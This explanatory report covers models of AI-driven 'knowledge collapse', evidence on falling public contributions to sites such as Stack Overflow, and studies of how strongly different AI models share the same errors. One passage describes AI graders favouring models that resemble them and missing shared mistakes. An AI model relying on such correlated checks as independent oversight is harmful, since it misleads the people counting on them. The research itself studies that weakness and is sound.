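Here κe is the precision that everyone's effort adds, and κ is larger when more people pool what they learn. Changes in the world, such as new diseases and treatments, add variance Σ² each period. If the stock X is 4 and Σ² = 0.05, contributions of 1 per period keep the stock at 4, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If contributions fall to 0.5 and stay there, the stock drops to 3.7 in the next period and eventually to 2.9. In the model the stock drops further than this, because people with less general knowledge have less reason to make an effort.

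### When the stock collapses

If X is zero, effort brings no reward, so nobody makes any and X stays at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this state *knowledge collapse*. A society can slide into it if a small stock of knowledge shrinks, but not if it grows.

Maintaining a stock of shared knowledge takes contributions of about Σ²X², so half the stock needs only a quarter of the contributions. But the reward for effort is proportional to √X, so halving the stock also cuts the reward by 29%. Effort is proportional to the reward raised to the power 1/(α−1), and this exponent is the elasticity of effort. If the elasticity is 4, a 29% cut in the reward reduces effort to a quarter, which matches the fall in the contributions needed. If it is above 4, which means that α − 1 is below 1/4, effort falls faster than the contributions needed and a small stock dies out. If it is below 4, a small stock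 recovers.

When effort is that elastic, the outcome also depends on how accurate the AI is. Below a certain accuracy, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts below a tipping point loses it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a second accuracy threshold, the general knowledge a society can sustain drops suddenly to zero, so every society ends in collapse. When effort is less elastic, there is no tipping point, but general knowledge still declines as the AI improves and approaches zero as the AI becomes perfect.

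The table shows an example without a trap, with α = 2, so the elasticity is only 1. The other values are arbitrary: 1/σ² = 0.5, λ = 1, w = 1, v = 0, κ = 10 and Σ² = 0.1. Each row shows where the society eventually settles.

| AI precision τ | Effort | Own situation right | General fact right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.29 | 63% | 96% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 80% | 92% | 0.72 |
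| 2 | 0.06 | 89% | 86% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 97% | 71% | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.0008 | 99.6% | 40% | 0.40 |

In the model, a moderately accurate AI makes people better off even though they have less general knowledge, but a very accurate one leaves them worse off than having no AI. Once people are right about their own situation 97% of the time, better advice can add little, while further losses of general knowledge do more harm as that knowledge gets scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak as AI accuracy increases, under a mild condition on what people know at the start.

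If effort is more elastic, general knowledge can collapse at a much lower AI precision. Suppose α = 1.2, which gives an elasticity of 5, and contributions count a hundred times as much as in the table (κ = 1,000). The stock of general knowledge then settles at about 6.8 without AI, but falls to zero with an AI whose precision is only 1.

The model implies that limiting the precision of AI recommendations could make people better off in the long run, if necessary after suspending the recommendations temporarily so that general knowledge can recover. No individual would want such a limit, because each generation does best with the most accurate advice available. Individual and collective interests conflict in the same way over how much weight to give a common adviser, but here the harm falls mostly on later generations.

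### Does AI add general knowledge?

The base model assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this the model's most empirically vulnerable assumption. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists, and to comparable systems in mathematics and weather prediction. AI may also make human effort more useful to others, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

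Acemoglu and colleagues consider the first possibility in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. If AI adds a fixed amount of precision to general knowledge each period, the stock of general knowledge can no longer fall to zero. They prove that the stock still declines as the AI's personal advice improves, but this result covers knowledge and effort, not welfare.

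The effect on welfare can be large. In the example from the table, people without AI contribute 2.9 units of precision per period. If AI adds 1 unit, about a third as much, expected payoffs are 0.75, 0.83, 0.88 and 0.90 at AI precisions of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so better advice makes people better off across this range. People still learn less and less for themselves, but the AI's discoveries keep general knowledge high enough for the advice to remain useful. Other values would give different numbers, but the pessimistic conclusion clearly depends heavily on whether AI adds to general knowledge. The extension also holds the AI's contribution fixed as its advice improves, although the same technical progress could well increase both.

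The discoveries that AI systems make in 2026 refute the assumption only if they add to what people can use. A proof that a computer has checked and anyone can read adds to the public stock of mathematics. A plausible medical hypothesis adds little until someone tests it, and a discovery that a company keeps secret adds nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can produce truly new results where correctness can be tested objectively, as in games, algorithm design and formal proofs, but are more doubtful where checking is slow or costly. AI discoveries therefore make collapse less likely in mathematics and parts of biology, but they don't replace the knowledge that teachers, judges or nurses build up through their work.

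AI also makes existing knowledge easier to find. In another extension of the model, the number of people who effectively pool their knowledge grows exponentially with AI precision, at a rate η. General knowledge still disappears as the AI approaches perfection if η is below 1/(2(α−1)), which is 0.5 when α is 2. If pooling improves faster than that, the theorem does not imply a collapse.

In the model, better pooling without more accurate personal advice always makes people better off, but it is a weak defence against collapse because the AI accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable rises only with the logarithm of the community's size. When effort is elastic enough for a trap to exist, making a very large community a thousand times larger raises that threshold by at most about 3.5 units of precision. The safety margin is also thin, because in very large communities the AI accuracy that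 is best for welfare is 1/α of the collapse threshold, and this fraction is at least 80% whenever a trap exists.

### Who keeps learning anyway?

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only to solve their own problem. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out people whose main purpose is to preserve and pass on knowledge. She compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies support the young long after having children of their own. Experienced teachers, editors and senior doctors may keep contributing when AI makes learning less rewarding for everyone else. Even a few such people would have the same mathematical effect as synthetic data, because their contributions would keep the stock of shared knowledge above zero.

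This is a good objection to the prediction of total collapse, and it also applies to universities and research institutes, which pay people directly to produce general knowledge. It is less reassuring about a gradual decline. Today's senior experts learned their trade by doing work that AI may take over from beginners, so the supply of experts could shrink decades later. Robbins herself cites research by Ide on how automating entry-level jobs interrupts the passing of skills from experts to novices.

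Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how elastic effort is. An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption, because a 10% cut in the reward would then reduce effort by at least a third. Licensing rules, legal liability and professional pride probably keep the elasticity far lower among doctors and engineers. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, accepts in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), that where training is mandatory, AI would erode general knowledge without eliminating it.

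A low elasticity rules out the trap, but AI can still leave people worse off. The table assumes an elasticity of 1, and people still end up worse off with very accurate AI than with none. In that case, it matters more whether anyone produces general knowledge for its own sake, and whether AI does.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people have worried about every major technology for storing or spreading knowledge, including writing, and that earlier predictions of decline proved wrong. They concede that AI differs from books and search engines because it can do the reasoning as well as store the result, so those failed predictions are only moderate evidence against the present worry.

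Other models suggest that the danger isn't specific to this one. In Rogers' paradox, a puzzle long known to biologists, copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but as more individuals copy, fewer check whether the copied behaviour still works, until copying has no advantage left. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues found the same result in simulations where people could also learn from an AI that tracked the population's average behaviour. The paradox disappeared when people who had copied something that didn't work could go back and learn for themselves. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a model in which AI gets worse as it trains on its own output. The damage to welfare depends on how much worse the AI gets and how strong people's incentives are to do the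 task without it.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

The best data come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares activity there with activity on similar sites that ChatGPT was likely to affect less. It estimates that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

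The decline has since become much steeper. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages, posted from two years before the release to three years after it. By the end, there were about 80% fewer questions than the earlier trend predicted. The decline was larger for languages that already had many questions on the site, which are probably also the languages AI models handle best.

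Han and colleagues also had an AI model sort 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists. But these are shares of a much smaller total. If Python questions fell by the same 80% as questions overall, the number of basic questions fell by about 96% and the number of advanced ones by nearly 30%. Advanced questions, which are more likely to produce new knowledge, seem to have declined too, though less than basic ones.

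It is harder to say how much of this AI caused. The 80% figure comes from extending a two-year trend for three more years, with no comparison group. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) calls AI an accelerant and not the only cause, citing the company's layoffs of 28% of its staff. The layoffs are weak evidence of an earlier problem, because they came in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

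*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) gives a better reason for caution. It compares 26 Reddit communities where people seek facts or advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The margin of error ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

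They then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. Different kinds of communities were already diverging at rates comparable to the effects that other researchers attribute to AI. For instance, posts in six communities for casual curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by 18% per year. Without a suitable comparison group, researchers could mistake this divergence for an effect of AI.

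Drift may therefore explain part of the early decline on Stack Overflow, but probably not most of the later one. Even a fall of 18% a year compounds to only 45% over three years, and the 80% decline is on top of any existing trend. Ibrahim and Zaki's main result also covers only the first six months, when fewer people used AI. In 2024 and 2025, the number of posts in the advice communities was 24% higher relative to the hobby communities, but changes in how Google displayed Reddit may have contributed. AI-written posts could hide a fall in human ones, although tests with detection software suggested that the AI-written share rose by only two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities.

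The difference between the two sites makes sense if people mainly use AI instead of the sites for questions that have a standard answer. A programmer can run the AI's code and see at once whether it works, but someone with a legal problem can't easily test the answer and may want to hear from people who have been through the same thing.

### Wikipedia

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) selected 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, write an article for each title and measured how similar it was to Wikipedia's version. If ChatGPT draws people away from Wikipedia, readers and editors should lose interest mainly in the articles it can imitate well.

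After ChatGPT's release, monthly views of articles up to six months old fell by about 29,000 for the similar group relative to the dissimilar one. The relative fall in edits was about seven a month, which was not significant at the 5% level. Most of the gap came from increased activity on the dissimilar articles, while activity on the similar ones hardly changed. That increase may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so articles about later events would tend to fall into the dissimilar group, and those events may have attracted more attention.

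Acemoglu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, cite it as evidence that people read and write articles less where ChatGPT is a good substitute. That overstates the result for writing, because Lyu and colleagues call the evidence on edits inconclusive. They also mention an earlier study that found no significant drop in Wikipedia activity as a whole.

### Fewer contributions or less knowledge?

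Even a real fall in public contributions may not mean that people know less. Many of the basic questions that people stopped asking on Stack Overflow had probably been answered there already, and answering them again would add almost nothing to what programmers collectively know. Kallel and El Louadi also warn that reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents, where researchers can't see it. In that case the knowledge still exists, but fewer people can use or correct it.

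*Coding Alone?*, a study of the software platform GitHub, tracked the same people over time and found a weaker link between how much they produced and how much they took part in public reviews, comments and discussions. Their work continued while the public exchange around it declined. This fits the idea that AI reduces what people contribute to others as a by-product of their work, but it doesn't show that they understand less or that software has become worse.

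A direct test would measure general knowledge, for example by checking whether programmers who rely heavily on AI can still solve unfamiliar problems without it, and whether new kinds of problems take longer to get a reliable public answer. Kallel and El Louadi propose testing whether AI recommendations eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. That wouldn't test the base model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which the AI's accuracy is fixed and only people's ability to benefit from it declines.

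In programming, people contribute much less in public than they did before ChatGPT, which supports the first step of the argument. The evidence doesn't yet show a decline in general knowledge, let alone one that discourages further learning. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a Google paper by Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), lists damage to shared knowledge among the possible long-run costs of AI, but describes the link from less learning to fewer shared contributions as researchers' speculation.

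## How correlated are the errors of today's AI models?

Several research teams have given many AI models the same questions and found that the models share far more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. The figures depend heavily on the task and on what counts as sharing a mistake. This overlap makes using several models less of a safeguard against the mistakes of any one. If models from different companies made independent mistakes, a hospital could have one check another, and doctors would keep their errors diverse as long as they chose different products.

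### What counts as sharing a mistake

Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions and each gets 20 wrong. They are both wrong on eight questions, and on five of those eight they pick the same wrong option.

If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 20% of 20% of the questions, or four. The *error correlation* measures the excess over that number. If we score each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0, as with the two reviewers earlier, it is (0.08 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25. *Agreement when both err* is the share of joint errors on which the models give the same wrong answer. Here it is five in eight, or 63%, compared with 33% for models that pick a wrong option at random. The *joint failure rate*, β, is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, here 8%. Adding models can lower β but never raise it, because one right answer prevents a joint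 failure.

Which of these measures matters depends on how people use the models. Error correlation matters to somebody who averages forecasts, while β matters to an institution that needs only one reviewer to notice a fault. In a vote among several options, it also matters whether the wrong answers coincide. If nine of 15 models are wrong but split evenly among three wrong options, the right answer wins with six votes to three for each wrong option. If all nine pick the same wrong option, that option wins by nine votes to six.

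The rate at which two models give the same answer is a misleading measure of how correlated their errors are, because accurate models often agree when both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions, while for two with 50% accuracy the minimum is 25%. Without a correction for accuracy, any general improvement in AI would look like an increase in correlated errors.

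Their own measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, makes this correction:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A language model assigns a probability to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and every question has k options, it is

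p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

Suppose each model in the example puts all its probability on one option. The models agree on the 68 questions both get right and give the same wrong answer on five others, so observed agreement is 73%. Expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%, and CAPA is about 0.22. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would.

CAPA's own weakness is that it depends on the models' confidence. Take two identical copies of a model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every yes-or-no question. Their observed and expected agreement are both 58%, so CAPA is 0. If the copies instead put all their probability on one answer each time and were right on 70% of questions, CAPA would be 1. Models can therefore seem to become more alike just by becoming more confident. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, so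 this probably doesn't explain their main results.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had collected. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% at random.

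Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting. Tempting options attract human candidates too. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the leaderboard data show that models share misconceptions, but not whether they share more of them than people do.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors. Using a statistical model, Kim and colleagues estimated that agreement on Helm is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same gain in accuracy adds about five points, a shared company adds seven, and a shared base architecture adds eight.

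Models from different companies don't always make errors independently either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The two findings are only partly independent, because both teams used the Hugging Face leaderboard.

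Shared mistakes also undermine the now common practice of using one model to mark another's work. A marker that makes the same mistake as the model it marks will accept the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One marker, Qwen2.5-72B, judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine markers gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

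The same paper gives some evidence that differences between models are useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in a task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for their teachers. They gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the teacher's. The accuracy gap between teacher and student accounted for most of this relationship, but a weaker link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it.

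### A simulated job market

In a test closer to real decisions, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all advertise the same job and each invite the top quarter of applicants to an interview. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no invitation. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants got no invitation. If all the firms used the same model, they would invite the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no invitation.

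These exclusion rates don't measure mistakes, because twenty firms with perfect judgement would also all invite the same quarter of applicants. To find out whether the right people got jobs, Kim and colleagues rated 450 résumé-job pairs by hand and simulated a market in which each firm hires one person. Among the arrangements that used AI, the applicants with the best human ratings fared worst when all firms shared one randomly chosen model. They fared best when each firm used one of the AI companies' latest models, although these were more alike than models picked at random. In this simulation, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

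The models' deviations from the human ratings were also correlated, at about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. This figure probably overstates how correlated the models' errors are, because when a human rating is wrong, every model that disagrees with it appears to err in the same direction. If the human rater and the two models were equally noisy and their errors were independent, the correlation would still be 0.5.

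### Forecasts and estimates

Forecasting avoids the problem of a faulty human rating, since events supply the answers. In the comparison with the Metaculus community described earlier, Spiro also measured how the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro moved together over the 568 questions. The three pairwise correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of judges, averaging all three models is only as good as averaging 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3, which seems to be a slip.)

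Spiro questioned the models in 2025 about events going back to 2019, so they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Leaving out the 154 questions whose outcomes all three models seemed to know hardly changed the average correlation, which was then 0.78. But questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models knew remained, and those would make the models look less alike than they are.

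Some of the correlation also comes from chance, as in the earlier coin-toss example. The community's squared error of 0.100 on the remaining questions gives an idea of how much, since good forecasters with access to the news couldn't do better. The models' squared errors were between 0.212 and 0.248, so chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 at most. The rest of the 0.78 must come from something the models have in common. These are older models without access to news, so the 0.78 may not hold for newer forecasting systems that search for evidence.

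*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analyzes 2.5 million answers that 15 small and medium-sized open models gave to 529 questions about quantities people can only estimate. Errors, measured in powers of ten, had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between two answers from different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by less than 2%.

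Letting copies of a model discuss the question didn't help either. After two rounds of reading one another's answers and revising their own, the copies had reduced the spread of their answers by 93%, but their shared error was almost unchanged.

Repeated answers can be just as uniform on multiple-choice questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to and with the options in random order. The model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time on three of the questions.

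Results are similar for models that answer questions about pictures. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 of these models and found an average error correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family, such as successive versions from one developer, and 0.53 between models of different families.

The table lists these results alongside correlations from Chen, who used models on sale in June 2026. The last column is calculated with the formula for the effective number of judges, which describes the benefit of averaging and is only a rough guide to the benefit of voting.

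| Source | Models and task | Average error correlation | Worth how many independent models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 models, estimates | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Bugaud | 17 models, questions about pictures | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Chen | 67 models, mathematics | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Chen | 15 models, hard multiple-choice questions | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Chen | 18 models, programming | 0.27 | 3.2 |
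| Chen | 52 models, multiple-choice science questions | 0.25 | 3.8 |

Even the lowest of these correlations is near the top of the 0.1 to 0.3 range that Spiro cites for human forecasters. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a large panel of models would be worth no more than about four independent models on any of them.

### Why pairs don't determine joint failure

Pairwise correlation is enough to calculate the benefit of averaging, but not to calculate β for three or more models.

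Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong half the time. In every pair, both models are wrong on a quarter of the questions, exactly as independence would predict, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The third model's errors can still depend on those of the other two in different ways:

| When the third model is wrong | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong (β) | Majority wrong |
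|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of the others is | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Independently of the others | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| When both or neither of the others are | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Comparing the models two at a time shows no difference between the rows. Yet β is 0, 1/8 or 1/4, and a majority vote is wrong three quarters, half or a quarter of the time, respectively. The vote is most accurate in the row with the highest β because, whenever there is a mistake in that row, either every model is wrong or only one is and the others outvote it. Chen uses the first and last rows to prove that β cannot be calculated from pairwise figures alone.

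Estimating β from pairs requires an assumption about how the errors fit together. A standard one is Turkmen and colleagues' model of votes, in which each hidden score has a shared part and a private part. Chen fitted this vote model to the answers that 67 AI models from 21 providers gave to 330 competition mathematics problems. The hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.78, from which the vote model predicts that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems. They failed together on 5.2%, about 2.5 times as many. Allowing each pair of AI models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

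The right-or-wrong scores correlate at only 0.53. Using that number as the correlation between the hidden scores would give a predicted β of 0.16%, which is more than thirty times too low. Chen acknowledges making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

The remaining gap probably exists because there are some problems that no model can solve. The standard assumption gives each extra model some chance of solving any problem through its private component, so the predicted β keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows. But if 5% of problems are beyond all the models, β can't fall below 5%, however large the pool. This fits Chen's results, in which the gap grew with the number of models. The prediction was accurate for pairs but 2.5 times too low for the full pool. Pairwise correlation is therefore a good guide when one model checks another, but it can make a large panel look much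 safer than it is.

### How often every model fails

Chen measured β on several other kinds of question:

| Questions | Models | Times all were wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
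| Graduate-level science, open answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The last two rows use questions from the same science test. With four options to choose from, the models never all got the same question wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers to 79 of the questions, all 18 models failed on the same ten. For the 11 models tested both ways, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

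Luck probably explains much of the difference. If 18 models each picked one of four options at random, the chance that all of them would be wrong would be 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. A β near zero on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't show that any of the models knew the answer. Most questions people ask AI models have no list of options, so the open-answer result is more relevant.

It is also the less certain one, because five AI models graded the written answers against the official ones. Chen counted an answer as right if most of the graders accepted it. β would be 3.8% if one grader's approval were enough and 24.1% if all the graders had to approve. The true rate may also be higher because Chen could use only the 79 questions that all 18 models had answered completely, and the questions left out were harder.

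Each of these rates is based on at most nineteen joint failures, and the estimate that joint failure on mathematics is 2.5 times as common as predicted has a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. The source is a preprint by a single author at a company, KAIKAKU, though Chen has released the answers and code so that others can check the results. The pool excluded versions of the models built to reason at length before answering, and its best member solved only 83.6% of the mathematics problems. Since β can't exceed the error rate of the best model, stronger models will lower it on questions like these. The contribution of the other models may not improve as fast. About a third of the problems that Chen's best model got wrong were not solved by any other model.

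### Hard questions, faulty answer keys or shared training?

The remedy for correlated errors depends on their cause. If models share errors because their developers train them on the same text, somebody could train a model on different text. If a question is too hard for anybody, replacing AI with human judgement won't help. If the answer key is wrong, the models haven't made a mistake.

Some answer keys are wrong. Bradley examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. Six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Bradley regards such questions as exceptional, and on most of the 160 the models' answers varied more.

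Even a few faulty questions can make accurate models' errors look correlated. Suppose 5% of the questions on a test have a wrong answer key, every model is marked wrong on these, and the models err independently on the other 95%. If each model misses 45% of the sound questions, the correlation between two models' errors is about 0.06. If each misses only 5% of them, it is about 0.49. The correlation rises because the faulty questions now make up 95% of the errors the two models share, instead of 21%. Questions that no model can answer have the same effect. So the finding that better models make more similar mistakes could come partly from the tests.

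Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty isn't an important cause of the trend. This is some evidence against the explanation, but they call the analysis preliminary. A general comparison of harder and easier questions also might not reveal a correlation like the one in the example, which comes from a small group of questions that everyone misses.

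The estimation questions provide a better check. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged the answers to 5.5% of these questions as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result well either. On questions that were merely hard, some models would guess too high and others too low, but these models tended to miss in the same direction. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency, the errors of different models correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. They caution that a question's wording could also push every model the same way.

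Bugaud's correlation falls only from 0.67 within model families to 0.53 between them, and Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't detect a difference at all. The gap would be much larger if the cause lay in what each company does differently, so these results point to things nearly all developers have in common, such as training on text from the public internet and then adjusting the model to suit human raters. Spiro lists both as possible causes, along with similar architecture, but couldn't separate them.

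Small experiments suggest that models trained on the same data can make different mistakes if their methods differ enough. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same Californian housing data and found that the models' errors were all positively correlated, most strongly between similar methods. When they did the same with a set of images, two networks designed for images made very similar errors, but these correlated only weakly with the errors of other types of model. Such differences may be harder to achieve with language models. Goel and colleagues found signs that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes much less similar to those of other models.

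A direct test would be to train some large language models by the same method on separate bodies of text, and others by different methods on the same text, then compare their errors on questions with carefully checked answers. None of these teams did that, and it would be very expensive. Until somebody does, it will be hard to say how much of the correlation developers could remove by building their models differently.

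## Does correlation rise when conditions are new or hostile?

Researchers mostly measure error correlation on ordinary test questions, but institutions most need their checks during unusual events, such as a new disease or a deliberate attack. Models that err independently on familiar questions may err together on unfamiliar ones, or when someone is trying to make them fail. A hospital could compare two models for a year, find their errors nearly independent, and then have both err on the same cases when a new disease appears.

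The claim is that models share a larger part of their errors when conditions are new. New conditions also usually make models less accurate, but lower accuracy alone doesn't make their errors more correlated.

### A model of common shocks

Suppose a fraction π of questions defeats every model (π is just a probability here). On all other questions, each model errs independently with probability q. Each model's error rate is then

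e = π + (1 − π)q

and two models are both wrong with probability π + (1 − π)q². The same calculation as for the two reviewers earlier then gives the error correlation:

ρ = π(1 − q)/e

Suppose q is 5%. If 1% of questions defeat every model, each model is wrong about 6% of the time and ρ is 0.16. If that share rises to 10%, the error rate rises to 14.5% and ρ to 0.66. The last column of the table shows the case where the error rate reaches 14.5% because the models make more separate mistakes.

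| | Ordinary conditions | More common shocks | More separate mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that defeat every model (π) | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Error rate on other questions (q) | 5% | 5% | 13.6% |
| Each model's overall error rate | 6.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Error correlation | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Two models both wrong | 1.2% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Majority of five models wrong | 1.1% | 10.1% | 3.0% |

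Accuracy is the same in the last two columns, but a second model catches about 80% of the first one's errors in the last column and only 29% in the middle one. Whether new conditions weaken a group of models therefore depends on whether the added mistakes are shared or independent.

We have good reason to expect some common shocks, because *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists several causes of error that could affect many models at once: some problems are too hard for any computer, some prompts differ greatly from the training data, and models copy factual errors from the text they learn from. Copied errors may matter as much on familiar topics as on new ones, because a popular misconception appears in every model's training data.

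Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found common shocks in software. They had AI coding agents write 48 programs to the same specification and ran each program on a million random inputs. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, and three programs voting together failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input on average. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. They took the specification from an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by different people also failed together, so this kind of shock isn't peculiar to AI.

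### Why comparisons can mislead

A change in accuracy can change the measured correlation even if the link between the models stays the same. In the vote model described earlier, each model has a hidden score and errs when that score falls below a threshold. Suppose two models' hidden scores correlate at 0.5. Their errors then correlate at 0.20 if each model errs on 5% of questions, and at 0.29 if each errs on 20%. A researcher who compared easy familiar questions with hard new ones could report that the correlation rose by almost half, although only the difficulty had changed.

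It also matters that the same models answer both sets of questions. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, so testing old models on old questions and new models on new ones would mix the effect of the questions with the effect of the models' accuracy.

Shared guessing habits on multiple-choice tests could also be mistaken for shared gaps in knowledge, especially on unfamiliar questions, where models presumably guess more. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the answers of 24 models. Beyond differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question.

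Economists studying financial crises found another problem, which is that measured correlation can be higher in extreme cases even when the process producing the data hasn't changed. Loretan and English give a simple example in *Evaluating "correlation breakdowns" during periods of market volatility*, using two normally distributed variables, x and y, whose correlation is 0.5. They split a large sample by the size of x. The correlation is 0.81 among the 5% of cases with the most extreme values of x, and 0.45 among the rest.

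This happens because y depends partly on x and partly on separate noise. When x varies more and the noise doesn't, x accounts for more of the variation in y. If the variance of x in a subsample is k times its usual value, the correlation there is

ρ/√(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/k)

In the extreme group k is about 5.6, which gives 0.81.

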